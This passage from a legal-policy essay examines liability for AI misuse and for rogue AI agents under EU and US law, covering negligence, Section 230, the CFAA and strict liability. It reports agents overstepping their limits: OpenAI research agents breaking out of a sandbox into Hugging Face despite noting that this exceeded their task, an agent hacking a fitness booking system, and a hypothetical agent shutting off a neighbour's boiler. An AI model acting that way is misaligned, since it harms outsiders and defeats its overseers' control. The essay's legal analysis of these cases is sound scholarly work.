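Whether the Cyber Resilience Act reaches a hosted model therefore depends on how a company sells it. If the developer offers its own desktop assistant, the Act treats remote processing that the assistant needs as part of the product, so the model behind it is probably covered. If the hospital's supplier sells an app that calls another company's model, the supplier is the manufacturer, and the model is probably outside the Act because the supplier did not design it or have it designed. The supplier would still have to consider the model's weaknesses when it assesses the risks of its own product. And if the hospital only uses a website, the Act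 generally does not apply at all. (Medical devices, such as the diagnostic tool in earlier examples, are exempt.)

NIS2 fills much of this gap, since it treats software that customers use over the internet as a kind of cloud service. The directive does not mention AI models, so a developer could dispute whether its hosted model qualifies, but an ordinary commercial service looks hard to exclude. NIS2 requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, which is about as vague as "adequate", but a separate EU regulation sets out detailed requirements for cloud providers. The hospital must consider its suppliers' security before it gives an agent access, and cannot escape that duty by blaming the developer.

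But the hospital has limited ability to check. In a working draft on AI security policy, ekr (2026) points out that customers of a hosted model have to send it their data and trust the provider not to misuse the data and to return appropriate answers. A large bank may be able to negotiate an audit, but a small clinic will usually have to accept the standard terms.

American law has no single equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mostly on its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has acted against companies at different points in the supply chain. In 2020 it acted against Ascension Data & Analytics, a mortgage-data firm, for failing to supervise a supplier that had left the text of borrowers' documents unprotected online. In 2024 it acted against a supplier, Blackbaud, even though the intruder had used one customer's password to move through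 databases that Blackbaud hosted for many others. If the FTC took the same approach to a leak involving an AI agent, it could hold both the deployer and the software firm responsible, and the developer too if its own security was unreasonable or it had broken a promise.

The FTC's security orders can also be too vague to enforce. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable security without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing. The decision limits the orders the agency can obtain, but the agency can still treat careless security as unfair.

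### Would a fixed standard help?

Developers have reasonable objections to detailed rules. A law that listed specific encryption methods or network settings could be outdated within a year or two, and companies might spend money on obsolete measures to satisfy inspectors. Google expects its concrete measures to "evolve substantially". A public list could also help attackers, who would know which defences to expect and could concentrate on whatever the list left out. Anthropic gives a similar reason for redacting parts of its public roadmap.

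These objections apply mainly to lists of measures. A law could instead require a result, such as that a model able to automate AI research must withstand attacks by a criminal syndicate or a determined insider. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the published requirement about how a company meets it, and the company could change its methods whenever it liked. The required level of protection would also rise automatically as attackers improved. This may matter a great deal if criminals start using AI to do what once took an intelligence agency, although it would make the cost of compliance hard to predict.

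A result-based standard is hard to verify. An inspector can see whether a disk is encrypted, but nobody can directly observe whether a company would withstand an attack that has not happened. Such a standard needs realistic test attacks by people independent of the company and a confidential way to report what they find. The EU's code already combines specific measures with a result-based standard, because it lists measures but accepts others that achieve the same objective. Its weaknesses are that the company chooses who carries out the test attacks and may not need an outside review.

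*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US standards agency, NIST, write voluntary security standards for frontier developers, starting with protection against criminal syndicates and insiders and moving up to foreign intelligence agencies. These standards could have some legal effect without a new statute. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their frameworks, and a developer that promised to meet a NIST level would be bound by that promise. Courts could also use the standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A developer could still decline to adopt the standards, as long as its framework did not claim that it had adopted them.

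## Who answers when a person misuses a model?

A person who uses a model to commit a crime is guilty of that crime. The law is much less clear about what the developer and the deployer owe the victims. As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have reached a final judgment against the developer of a general-purpose model for a crime a user committed with the model.

A person who uses a model to commit a crime is easy to hold responsible because criminal law treats the model as a tool. According to the technology blog Techdirt, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in August 2026 that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing" under the federal hacking law. It can be hard to decide which person that is if nobody asked for the break-in, but not if a criminal ordered it.

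When someone uses a model to commit a crime, the company that supplies it is rarely guilty too, because an accomplice generally has to know about the crime and mean to help. Prosecutors have started to test this. Florida's attorney general is conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Most victims will have to rely on civil law, and they have a practical reason to sue the company, since the criminal may be abroad, penniless or dead.

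### An attack on a hospital, step by step

Suppose a criminal group subscribes to a coding assistant that a small software firm has built on a developer's hosted model. The group uses it to break into a hospital in California. The developer's safeguards should prevent this but fail. The software firm receives two automatic warnings about the account, but nobody reads them. The group locks the hospital's computers and demands a ransom. An ambulance has to take a stroke patient to another hospital, and the delay leaves her with permanent brain damage.

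The patient sues the developer and the software firm for negligence. She must first show that they owed her a **duty**. People in California must generally take ordinary care, but they normally don't have to protect others from a third party's crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the state's Supreme Court said such a duty can arise if the defendant has a special relationship with the victim or the criminal, or helped to create the danger. The patient has never dealt with the developer, so she would argue that it helped to create the danger because its model did much of the hacking.

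A ruling from March 2026 gives her some support. In *Bouck v. Meta*, victims of an investment fraud alleged that Meta's AI tools had written parts of the scam advertisements. According to the law professor Eric Goldman's blog post *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), the judge held that they did not need to show a special relationship, because they alleged that Meta had done more than "sit idle". The developer could reply that courts sometimes refuse to recognise a duty even when the harm is foreseeable. For example, California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that employers owed no duty to workers' families who caught COVID-19 from them, partly because the number of possible lawsuits was large. A developer with hundreds of millions of users could make a similar argument.

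The patient must next show **breach**, meaning that a reasonable developer would have done something that this one did not. A failed safeguard does not prove carelessness, since even a careful developer's safeguards sometimes fail. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent on average. If better monitoring costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $500 million attack by one percentage point, it prevents an average of $5 million of harm a year, so going without it would be careless.

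Nobody has reliable figures like these for frontier models, so a court would probably also consider what other developers do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on crimes involving AI agents, says industry standards are emerging for risk analysis, outside audits and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also describes an English rule that protects professionals who follow a practice accepted by a responsible body of their peers, as long as the practice is logical. American courts are freer to find a whole industry careless, as the tugboat case showed. The claim against the software firm is simpler, because reading the warnings would have taken almost no effort.

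The patient must then prove **causation**, meaning that the carelessness made a difference. The developer might argue that the group would have used another model or written the code itself. Records of the group's sessions could show how much of the work the model did and whether the group had the skill to do it alone. But the companies hold those records, so the patient may need a court order to see them.

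Even then, the developer can argue that the criminals' decision to attack was a superseding cause, meaning a later event that breaks the chain of causation. But a later act does not break the chain if it falls within the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless. *Operational Agency* (2026) applies this rule to AI. A hotel that leaves its master keys on an unattended desk can't escape liability by blaming the burglar, because burglary is the reason to lock up the keys. Developers build safeguards against hacking because criminals hack, so this defence looks weak in the hospital case. It would be stronger if the criminals had gone to extraordinary lengths to defeat sound safeguards. *Operational Agency* accepts that a malicious prompt can be a superseding cause, though the developer may still share liability if its tool was too easy to exploit.

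Foreseeability matters for both the duty and the chain of causation. Courts usually require the defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, and ransom attacks on hospitals are a familiar crime. *Acting with AI* (2026) points out that a developer cannot predict which false statement a model will produce, and that a user cannot predict the steps an agent will take. But it accepts that general foreseeability can help establish a duty, and describes dividing fault among several parties as the harder problem.

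California does have a rule for dividing damages among those at fault. Suppose the patient's medical costs and lost earnings come to $2 million, and the jury awards another $3 million for her suffering and assigns 70% of the fault to the criminals, 20% to the developer and 10% to the software firm. She can collect the full $2 million for financial losses from any of them, but each owes only its own share of the award for suffering, which is $600,000 for the developer. The developer might therefore have to pay as much as $2.6 million, especially if the software firm goes bankrupt.

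The hospital would have a harder case than its patient. It spent money recovering its systems but suffered no physical injury, so the rule against compensation for purely financial losses could block its claim. The companies would also blame the hospital's own security.

Victims can also argue that the model was a defective product. The court would then focus on the model's design rather than the developer's conduct, and for some kinds of defect victims would not have to prove carelessness. But courts have traditionally applied product liability law to physical goods, and victims would still have to prove that the defect caused the harm.

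### Does Section 230 protect what a model writes?

When internet companies are sued over their users' conduct, they often rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a false accusation on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Meta.

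A chatbot's answer is harder to attribute to someone else. Section 230 counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and a company whose model composes a new paragraph seems to fit that description. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees that it does not protect AI companies in such cases, according to Reason. One could object that a model only recombines what other people wrote in response to a user's request, but this is more convincing when the model repeats the user's text than when it writes something new.

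Two decisions by the same judge on March 24, 2026 suggest where Section 230's protection ends. In *Bouck*, he refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because Meta's tools had allegedly generated false statements in the advertisements. The scammers supplied the idea, but the judge considered the resulting language Meta's creation. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread advertisements the scammers had written. Section 230 protected Meta in that case because its tools treated all content alike.

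The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, when the judge dismissed their case under a federal statute that blocks many state-law claims over false statements about securities. Goldman points out that the argument that had overcome Meta's Section 230 defense also defeated the claim, because if Meta had helped write the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud.

No higher court has settled whether Section 230 covers chatbots. In August 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *The Pipe, Not the Posts* that courts had yet to decide Section 230's application to many generative AI features. Companies do not always rely on the statute. When a radio host sued OpenAI over a false ChatGPT story about embezzlement, the company won on ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party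 Liability*. In July 2026, a Delaware judge also relied on ordinary defamation precedents when she let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a claim over statements by Google's chatbot, though the case was still at an early stage, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Section 230 has also become less useful for ending a case early. In another August 2026 decision, the Ninth Circuit ruled that the statute gives companies a defence against liability, not immunity from being sued. Techdirt argues that this removes the statute's main benefit, ending weak cases before they became expensive.

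In the hospital case, Section 230 would probably give the developer little help because the model wrote new code for the attack. The developer might invoke the First Amendment instead. OpenAI has raised a free speech defence in a suit over the Florida State University shooting, and a victim's widow disputes it, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. That defence seems better suited to a chatbot's conversation than to a program that locks a hospital's computers.

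Members of Congress have proposed clearer rules. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers over defective designs. Another bill, from December 2025, would repeal Section 230 after two years. Neither appears to have become law.

### What happened after three real misuses

In November 2025 Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, a report on hackers who had used its Claude Code tool. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and automated 80–90% of the work. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

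The law had little practical effect on anyone involved. Hacking is a crime, but prosecutors can rarely try people whom a foreign government protects. No victim seems to have sued Anthropic, and one who did might have struggled to show more than financial loss. California's SB 53 was not yet in force and probably would not have required a report of stolen data anyway. The public learned of the campaign because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

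Weeks later, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began producing huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. Lieff Cabraser (2026), a law firm suing xAI, cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok generated about three million such images in 11 days, including 23,000 that appeared to show children. The firm alleges that xAI deliberately designed Grok to make explicit content and left out safeguards that every other major AI company used. If it can prove this, breach would be easier to show than in the hospital case, where the developer had safeguards that failed.

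xAI has tried to place responsibility on users. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, notes that the company was meanwhile defending suits that blamed xAI itself. A court could accept both claims, since a user's guilt does not excuse a company that carelessly made the crime easy. The women's proposed class action is continuing in California, where a judge refused in September to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. No court has yet decided whether xAI is liable.

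Legislators moved faster than the courts. In January 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Defiance Act, which would let victims sue over sexually explicit AI images made without their consent, as Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* reports. Minnesota enacted a ban on AI "nudification" on May 7. xAI sued to challenge it almost three months later, days before it was due to take effect. A judge has repeatedly refused to block the ban, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). A specific prohibition like this closes a duty gap for one kind of misuse, because nobody has to argue about what reasonable care would have required.

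The highest-stakes chatbot case concerns a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed two relatives at home and six people at a school, then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June after flagging it for "gun violence activity and planning", according to lawsuits reported by Michigan Public (2026). She opened a second account. Newsday reports that OpenAI had not told the police about the first account, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for this.

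Victims of the Tumbler Ridge school shooting and their families sued OpenAI in California for negligence, supplying a defective product, and aiding and abetting the shooting. British Columbia also sued in September, alleging that OpenAI's leadership rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police (Law360, *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in Canada, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

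On December 7 OpenAI argued that it had no duty to warn anyone, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). The California Supreme Court held in 1976 that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens someone may have to protect that person. OpenAI denies having a similar duty, and a chatbot company seems to know its users far less well than a therapist knows a patient. But OpenAI's staff had reviewed the conversations of the user in this case and considered them serious enough for a ban, which makes it harder to argue that violence was unforeseeable.

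The claim about ChatGPT's design does not depend on a duty to warn. In response, OpenAI points out that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals do not show what ChatGPT wrote in its other answers, but the conversations may. A judge has ordered OpenAI to disclose them with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

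A duty to warn could also have bad effects. If it applied only when staff had noticed a threat, a company could reduce its liability by looking less carefully. If it applied to every threat the company should have noticed, the company might flood police with reports about harmless users, such as novelists and angry teenagers. According to OPB, Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, sees the case as a warning against letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A statute could at least define which threats companies must report and protect those that report in good faith.

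### Should developers pay for their users' crimes?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For many misuses, that is plausibly the developer. The developer can protect every hospital at once by improving a model's safeguards, whereas thousands of hospitals would each have to pay for stronger defences. It can also see patterns across accounts that no victim could. A developer that never pays for misuse also has less reason to spend money on preventing it.

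Opponents reply that general-purpose tools have many lawful uses and that their makers cannot police every use. Nobody sues a phone company because kidnappers used its network to demand a ransom. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously refused to hold Twitter liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because the group behind it had used the platform like everyone else. A model can do more for a criminal than a phone line can, but lawful and criminal requests may look identical. The hospital's own security team might ask for the same help as the criminals. If developers had to pay for every attack, they might refuse both, and the hospital would be less safe.

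This objection is strong against strict liability but weaker against a duty of reasonable care, because a court can consider a tool's lawful uses when deciding what was reasonable. A developer might not have to refuse every request to test a network, but it might have to investigate an account that someone has been using to attack hospitals for a week. The deployer may sometimes be able to prevent the harm more easily than the developer. The software firm in the example knew who was paying for the account and had received the warnings.

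Developers can still fairly complain that they will learn what reasonable care requires only after a disaster, from a jury that has just heard from the victims. That uncertainty is the best argument for a liability shield with clear conditions.

### Protection in exchange for a safety plan

Several bills would limit developers' liability if they publish certain documents. The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some claims over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with their tools. Under Illinois's SB 3444, a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms", such as mass casualties, unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, according to the bill's official summary (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report.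 It could also meet these conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

As summarized, the bill would have required the developer to publish its protocol to get the shield, but not to show that the protocol was any good. In the hospital case, if the attack injured one patient, she could have sued the developer for carelessness. If the same carelessness led to a critical harm, with patients dying in many hospitals, victims' claims would have failed unless the developer had been reckless. Oddly, then, the shield would have applied only to the worst disasters. Its defenders could answer that these are the claims most likely to bankrupt a company, but an insurance requirement or a cap on damages would address that while still letting victims recover something from the developer.

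OpenAI backed the bill (Tolomia, 2026). Anthropic supported a different Illinois bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress (Fortune, 2026). Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, 2026). As Wisor describes it, the poll question did not mention the conditions attached to the exemption, so the result may overstate opposition to the bill OpenAI backed.

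SB 3444 does not appear to have advanced beyond committee. It went to the Illinois Senate's committee on AI and social media on February 18, 2026, the last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). It had a committee deadline of April 24, according to PPC Land (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, later called the company's blanket support for the bill an oversight and said OpenAI had never supported the liability shield, according to a WIRED report reposted in askhoma's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*. OpenAI then endorsed SB 315, the audit law that Illinois enacted in July.

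## Who is liable when an AI agent does harm that nobody ordered?

If an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own initiative, probably nobody can be convicted under American criminal law, because the main hacking statute requires a person who meant to get in. Victims who are injured or whose property is damaged can still sue the user, the deployer and the developer in civil court, but in the United States they normally have to prove that one of them was careless. Victims who have only lost money may get nothing.

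The harm can be trivial. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a user in Australia who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class.

### What the hacking law requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) dates from 1986. Its most general offence is intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. "Protected" covers practically any computer connected to the internet.

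Suppose the fitness studio had been in California. The agent got into the booking system and read the list of names, so a court would have to decide who committed the forbidden act. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the August 2026 ruling that only a person can do the "accessing", customers had told Perplexity's AI assistant to shop for them on Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court considered the customer to have accessed Amazon's computers. The assistant worked through the customer's own machine, and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The judges left open whether Perplexity would be doing the accessing if its agent had more autonomy or contacted Amazon's servers itself.

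On that reasoning, the man who wanted the fitness class may well have accessed the studio's system. But the offence also requires that he did so intentionally, and all he wanted was a place in the class. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, points out that federal prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The case against the user would be stronger if he had watched the agent try passwords and let it continue.

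The break-in at Hugging Face involved no customer. The law counts a company as a person, and the agents ran on OpenAI's systems during OpenAI's own test, so if any person accessed Hugging Face's computers, it was OpenAI. But there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew during the attack that its agents were inside Hugging Face. The agents noted in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, which comes close to the knowledge the statute requires, but an agent cannot be a defendant. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, thinks an agent's intention would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). A judge in the Amazon case asked at the hearing whether an AI agent ever has intent, according to a wire report on Stockopedia, but the court decided the case on the meaning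 of "access" and did not have to answer the question.

### Ways around the missing intention

Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, suggest that recklessness may be enough. One provision of the CFAA applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company might be reckless if it gives a highly capable model hacking tasks, switches off its safeguards and leaves it some outside connection. That seems a fair description of recklessness, but under this provision recklessness is enough only for the damage. The access must still be intentional, so a prosecutor would face the same obstacle as before.

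Their precedents have a similar weakness. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself between computers and caused far more disruption than he had meant. A court upheld his conviction, but he had designed the program to get into other people's computers. In 2021 a court allowed a CFAA claim against Porsche over a software update that had unintentionally damaged a car, but Porsche had meant to send the update. OpenAI, by contrast, had built a sandbox to keep its agents in.

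Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that after several such incidents companies can no longer deny knowing what their agents might do. The argument gets stronger with each incident, but knowing that something may happen usually amounts to recklessness rather than knowledge. Criminal law generally says that people know they will cause a result only if they are practically certain of it. If a company runs tens of thousands of agents and has lost control of dozens before, a prosecutor could argue that another break-in somewhere was practically certain. A court might still want proof that the company knew of the particular intrusion.

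Another possibility is the doctrine of the **innocent agent**. If a thief tricks a child into carrying a phone out of a shop, the law treats the thief as though he had carried it himself. The doctrine fits a case where a criminal orders an AI agent to hack a bank. But it assigns the act to the person with the guilty mind, so it can't assign the act to anyone if no one wanted the crime.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes how the roles can be reversed, because agents can now hire people. On the platform RentAHuman, one agent offered to pay someone to meet its user at a door in Barcelona with a cold Pepsi. Suppose a user asks an agent to recover a debt, and the agent hires a courier to collect the debtor's laptop from an office. The courier, believing the owner has agreed, is innocent. The user expected the agent to send stern letters. Only the agent planned a theft, and the law cannot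 convict software.

**Corporate liability** looks more promising, but a company may still escape it. American courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job, a principle the Supreme Court upheld in 1909. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts of the Hugging Face attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But an employee who broke in would have a guilty mind that the law could attribute to the employer, and the law recognises no such mind in an AI agent.

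Some courts let prosecutors combine what different employees knew. This could help show that OpenAI as a whole understood the danger, since different staff saw different warnings in May, June and July. But knowing about a danger is not the same as intending to break into Hugging Face.

The gap is narrower for crimes that do not require intent. In 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter after its neglected power lines started a wildfire, though nobody at the company had wanted a fire. Prosecutors could try a similar charge if an agent killed someone because its developer was grossly careless in testing it. They have no equally good option under the CFAA if an agent breaks into a computer system and only copies data.

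Prosecutors also don't seem eager to test the limits of the law. FBI director Kash Patel suggested in September 2026 that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models for a criminal purpose, Tucker reports. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed that June, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI for hacking, but it cannot change what the statute requires prosecutors to prove. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". That would achieve little if prosecutors still had to prove that the operator intended the break-in. Congress would have to create an offence that requires less than intent, such as recklessly running an agent that breaks into someone's computer.

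### Two proposals for assigning guilt

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* proposes making people directly responsible for the crimes of AI agents they use or work for. Users and hired workers would face strict liability for risks that are common knowledge, and anyone who knowingly bypassed a model's guardrails would commit a separate offence. Developers would face strict liability offences for public harm and systemic risks, and would have corporate governance duties. The paper rejects punishing the AI itself because it would be impractical.

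Strict criminal liability already exists in areas such as food safety, where a business can be guilty of selling contaminated food even if it took care. It usually applies to companies that control a process and can afford a fine. It would be harsh on the courier in the example and on the man who asked for a fitness class. "Common knowledge" is also a poor limit on criminal liability. After the headlines of July 2026, one could argue that everyone knows agents sometimes hack, which would put every user at risk of conviction for an innocent request.

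*Operational Agency* keeps the existing offences but changes the evidence used to prove them. It uses three features of the system as stand-ins for a human state of mind: the goal it was pursuing for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its built-in safeguards for care. A diagram of causes then links these features to the people who chose them. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy huge amounts of copyrighted material. Because the user's request was lawful, the inquiry would turn to whoever left out the safeguards and designed an agent that pursued its goal in this way.

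At Hugging Face, such an inquiry would find that OpenAI had trained its research model to be persistent and collaborative and had turned off the usual safeguards. These facts help show how much risk the company took, but not that anyone wanted a break-in, so the method seems better at proving carelessness than the intent the CFAA requires. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* raises a related difficulty for legal approaches that judge an agent as if it were human. Agents may soon copy themselves, erase their own memories and reason in ways that no human could. *Operational Agency* denies that it treats AI as human, but a jury would still have to decide when a machine's predictions resemble foresight closely enough.

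### One accident under four rules

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only over a violation of the act, so they too would have to prove intentional access. Most would therefore turn to tort law, the general law of civil wrongs.

In the earlier example, a landlord in an American city tells an AI agent to cut his heating bill. A small software firm built the agent on a developer's hosted model. One freezing weekend, the agent gets into the controls of the building next door and shuts off a shared boiler. A tenant there develops hypothermia, which costs her $200,000 in medical bills and lost income. A frozen pipe bursts and causes $60,000 of damage to the building. A bakery on the ground floor suffers no damage but has to close and loses $30,000 in sales.

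Under **negligence** law, the tenant has to show that at least one of the three defendants failed to take reasonable care. The landlord gave a normal instruction, but he may have been careless if the agent asked for permission to search the network and he agreed without reading the request. The software firm could have limited the agent to a list of the landlord's own devices, and not doing so looks careless if it would have taken an engineer two days. The tenant has a harder case against the developer, especially if it tested the model thoroughly and warned the firm that agents sometimes exceed their instructions.

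If all three defendants took sensible precautions and the agent found a way around them, the tenant would have to bear her own loss. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is still adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to outsiders. One argument for keeping negligence is that the law already leaves people to bear the losses from many accidents that careful people cause. An argument against it is that the tenant gained nothing from the agent, while the defendants all hoped to save or make money with it.

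She may also struggle to prove carelessness that did occur, because the defendants hold the records. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the event alone, such as when a self-driving car runs a red light. That inference is easier for a car because everyone agrees that it should stop, whereas nobody has established how often a carefully built agent causes harm like this. With three defendants, a court would also have to decide whose carelessness to infer. The California Supreme Court once dealt with a similar problem by requiring a whole surgical team to explain how a patient had been hurt under anaesthetic, but courts have rarely gone that far.

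**Vicarious liability** makes employers pay for wrongs that their employees commit as part of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the landlord's caretaker had gone next door and turned off the boiler to save money, the landlord would probably have to pay for the tenant's injury. An AI agent isn't an employee and has no legal duty of care to breach. A court or legislature could extend the rule to AI agents by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have been careless. It would then have to decide whether the "employer" was the landlord who gave the agent the task or one of the companies that determined how the agent would do it.

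Under **product liability** law, the tenant could argue that an agent able to contact any device on the network was defective, because restricting it to the landlord's devices would have made it safer at little cost. This resembles the negligence claim against the software firm, but she would not have to investigate how the firm's engineers behaved. The firm could reply that it sells a service, and American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. Product liability is also of little use when a company harms outsiders with a model it has never sold, like the one behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, lists internal deployment among the activities that product liability covers poorly.

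The tenant would do best under **strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities**. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* gives the example of blasting with dynamite, where debris may land somewhere unexpected despite every precaution, and the blaster still has to pay for the damage. American courts generally ask whether an activity is uncommon and whether it creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. A heating agent would probably fail both tests. Testing an unreleased model's hacking skills with its safeguards off is a much better candidate, though the harm is more likely to be stolen data than physical damage.

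Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. He thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. So for now, the tenant's chances depend mostly on whether she can prove carelessness.

### Weil's case for stricter liability

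Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House wants lawsuits, instead of new rules, to keep AI safe. That policy needs laws under which victims can win, but Stanciuc also reports that experts doubt American law covers rogue agents.

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that current law falls short and calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks (*Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, 2026). He had already argued for strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

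Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, begins his case for strict liability by arguing that developers and their customers receive most of the benefits of more capable AI, while third parties bear most of the risk. If developers had to pay for all the harm they cause, they would have a reason to look for precautions that no court has thought of yet. They might also delay a model when no known precaution is good enough. Under negligence law, a developer that has met the accepted standard has less reason to do either.

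The punitive damages are meant to make developers account for the risk of disasters too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and one of its agents causes $1 million of harm, in an incident that had a one in a thousand chance of becoming a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm from that risk was $100 million. But the developer could never pay more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss was only $10 million. A court could add roughly the $90 million difference to the award for the smaller incident, so that the developer would have to take the full risk into account even though the disaster never happened. An article in Noema defends the same idea, arguing that a company has no financial reason to care about additional harm beyond the amount that would bankrupt it.

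American courts would have trouble awarding such a sum. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. The award in the example would be 90 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never occurred, and experts' estimates might differ by a factor of a thousand.

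Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability would greatly increase duplicate insurance. The tenant, for example, may already have health insurance. If AI companies must insure against the same injuries, they will probably pass on some of the cost in their prices. Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce accidents, but people could still be worse off if the extra insurance cost them more than the added safety was worth. His argument seems strongest for ordinary accidents such as the boiler accident. It is weaker for catastrophes, because few people have insurance against them.

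Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas objects that AI norms are still too new for courts to rely on existing tort law, and he worries that differing state rules would burden small developers. Weil (2025) disputes this view in *The Case for AI Liability*. The lack of settled norms is a problem for negligence, because a jury has to decide what a reasonable developer would have done. Strict liability largely avoids that question, so Frazier's point about norms could count in favour of strict liability. His concern about small developers still applies, since a single large claim could ruin a start-up that had done nothing wrong.

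Weil also accepts that liability is poorly suited to providing public goods, which benefit people whether or not they pay for them. For example, a method for making agents stay within their instructions might help every developer, but liability gives each company a reason to protect only itself.

### "What do we do about the tool?"

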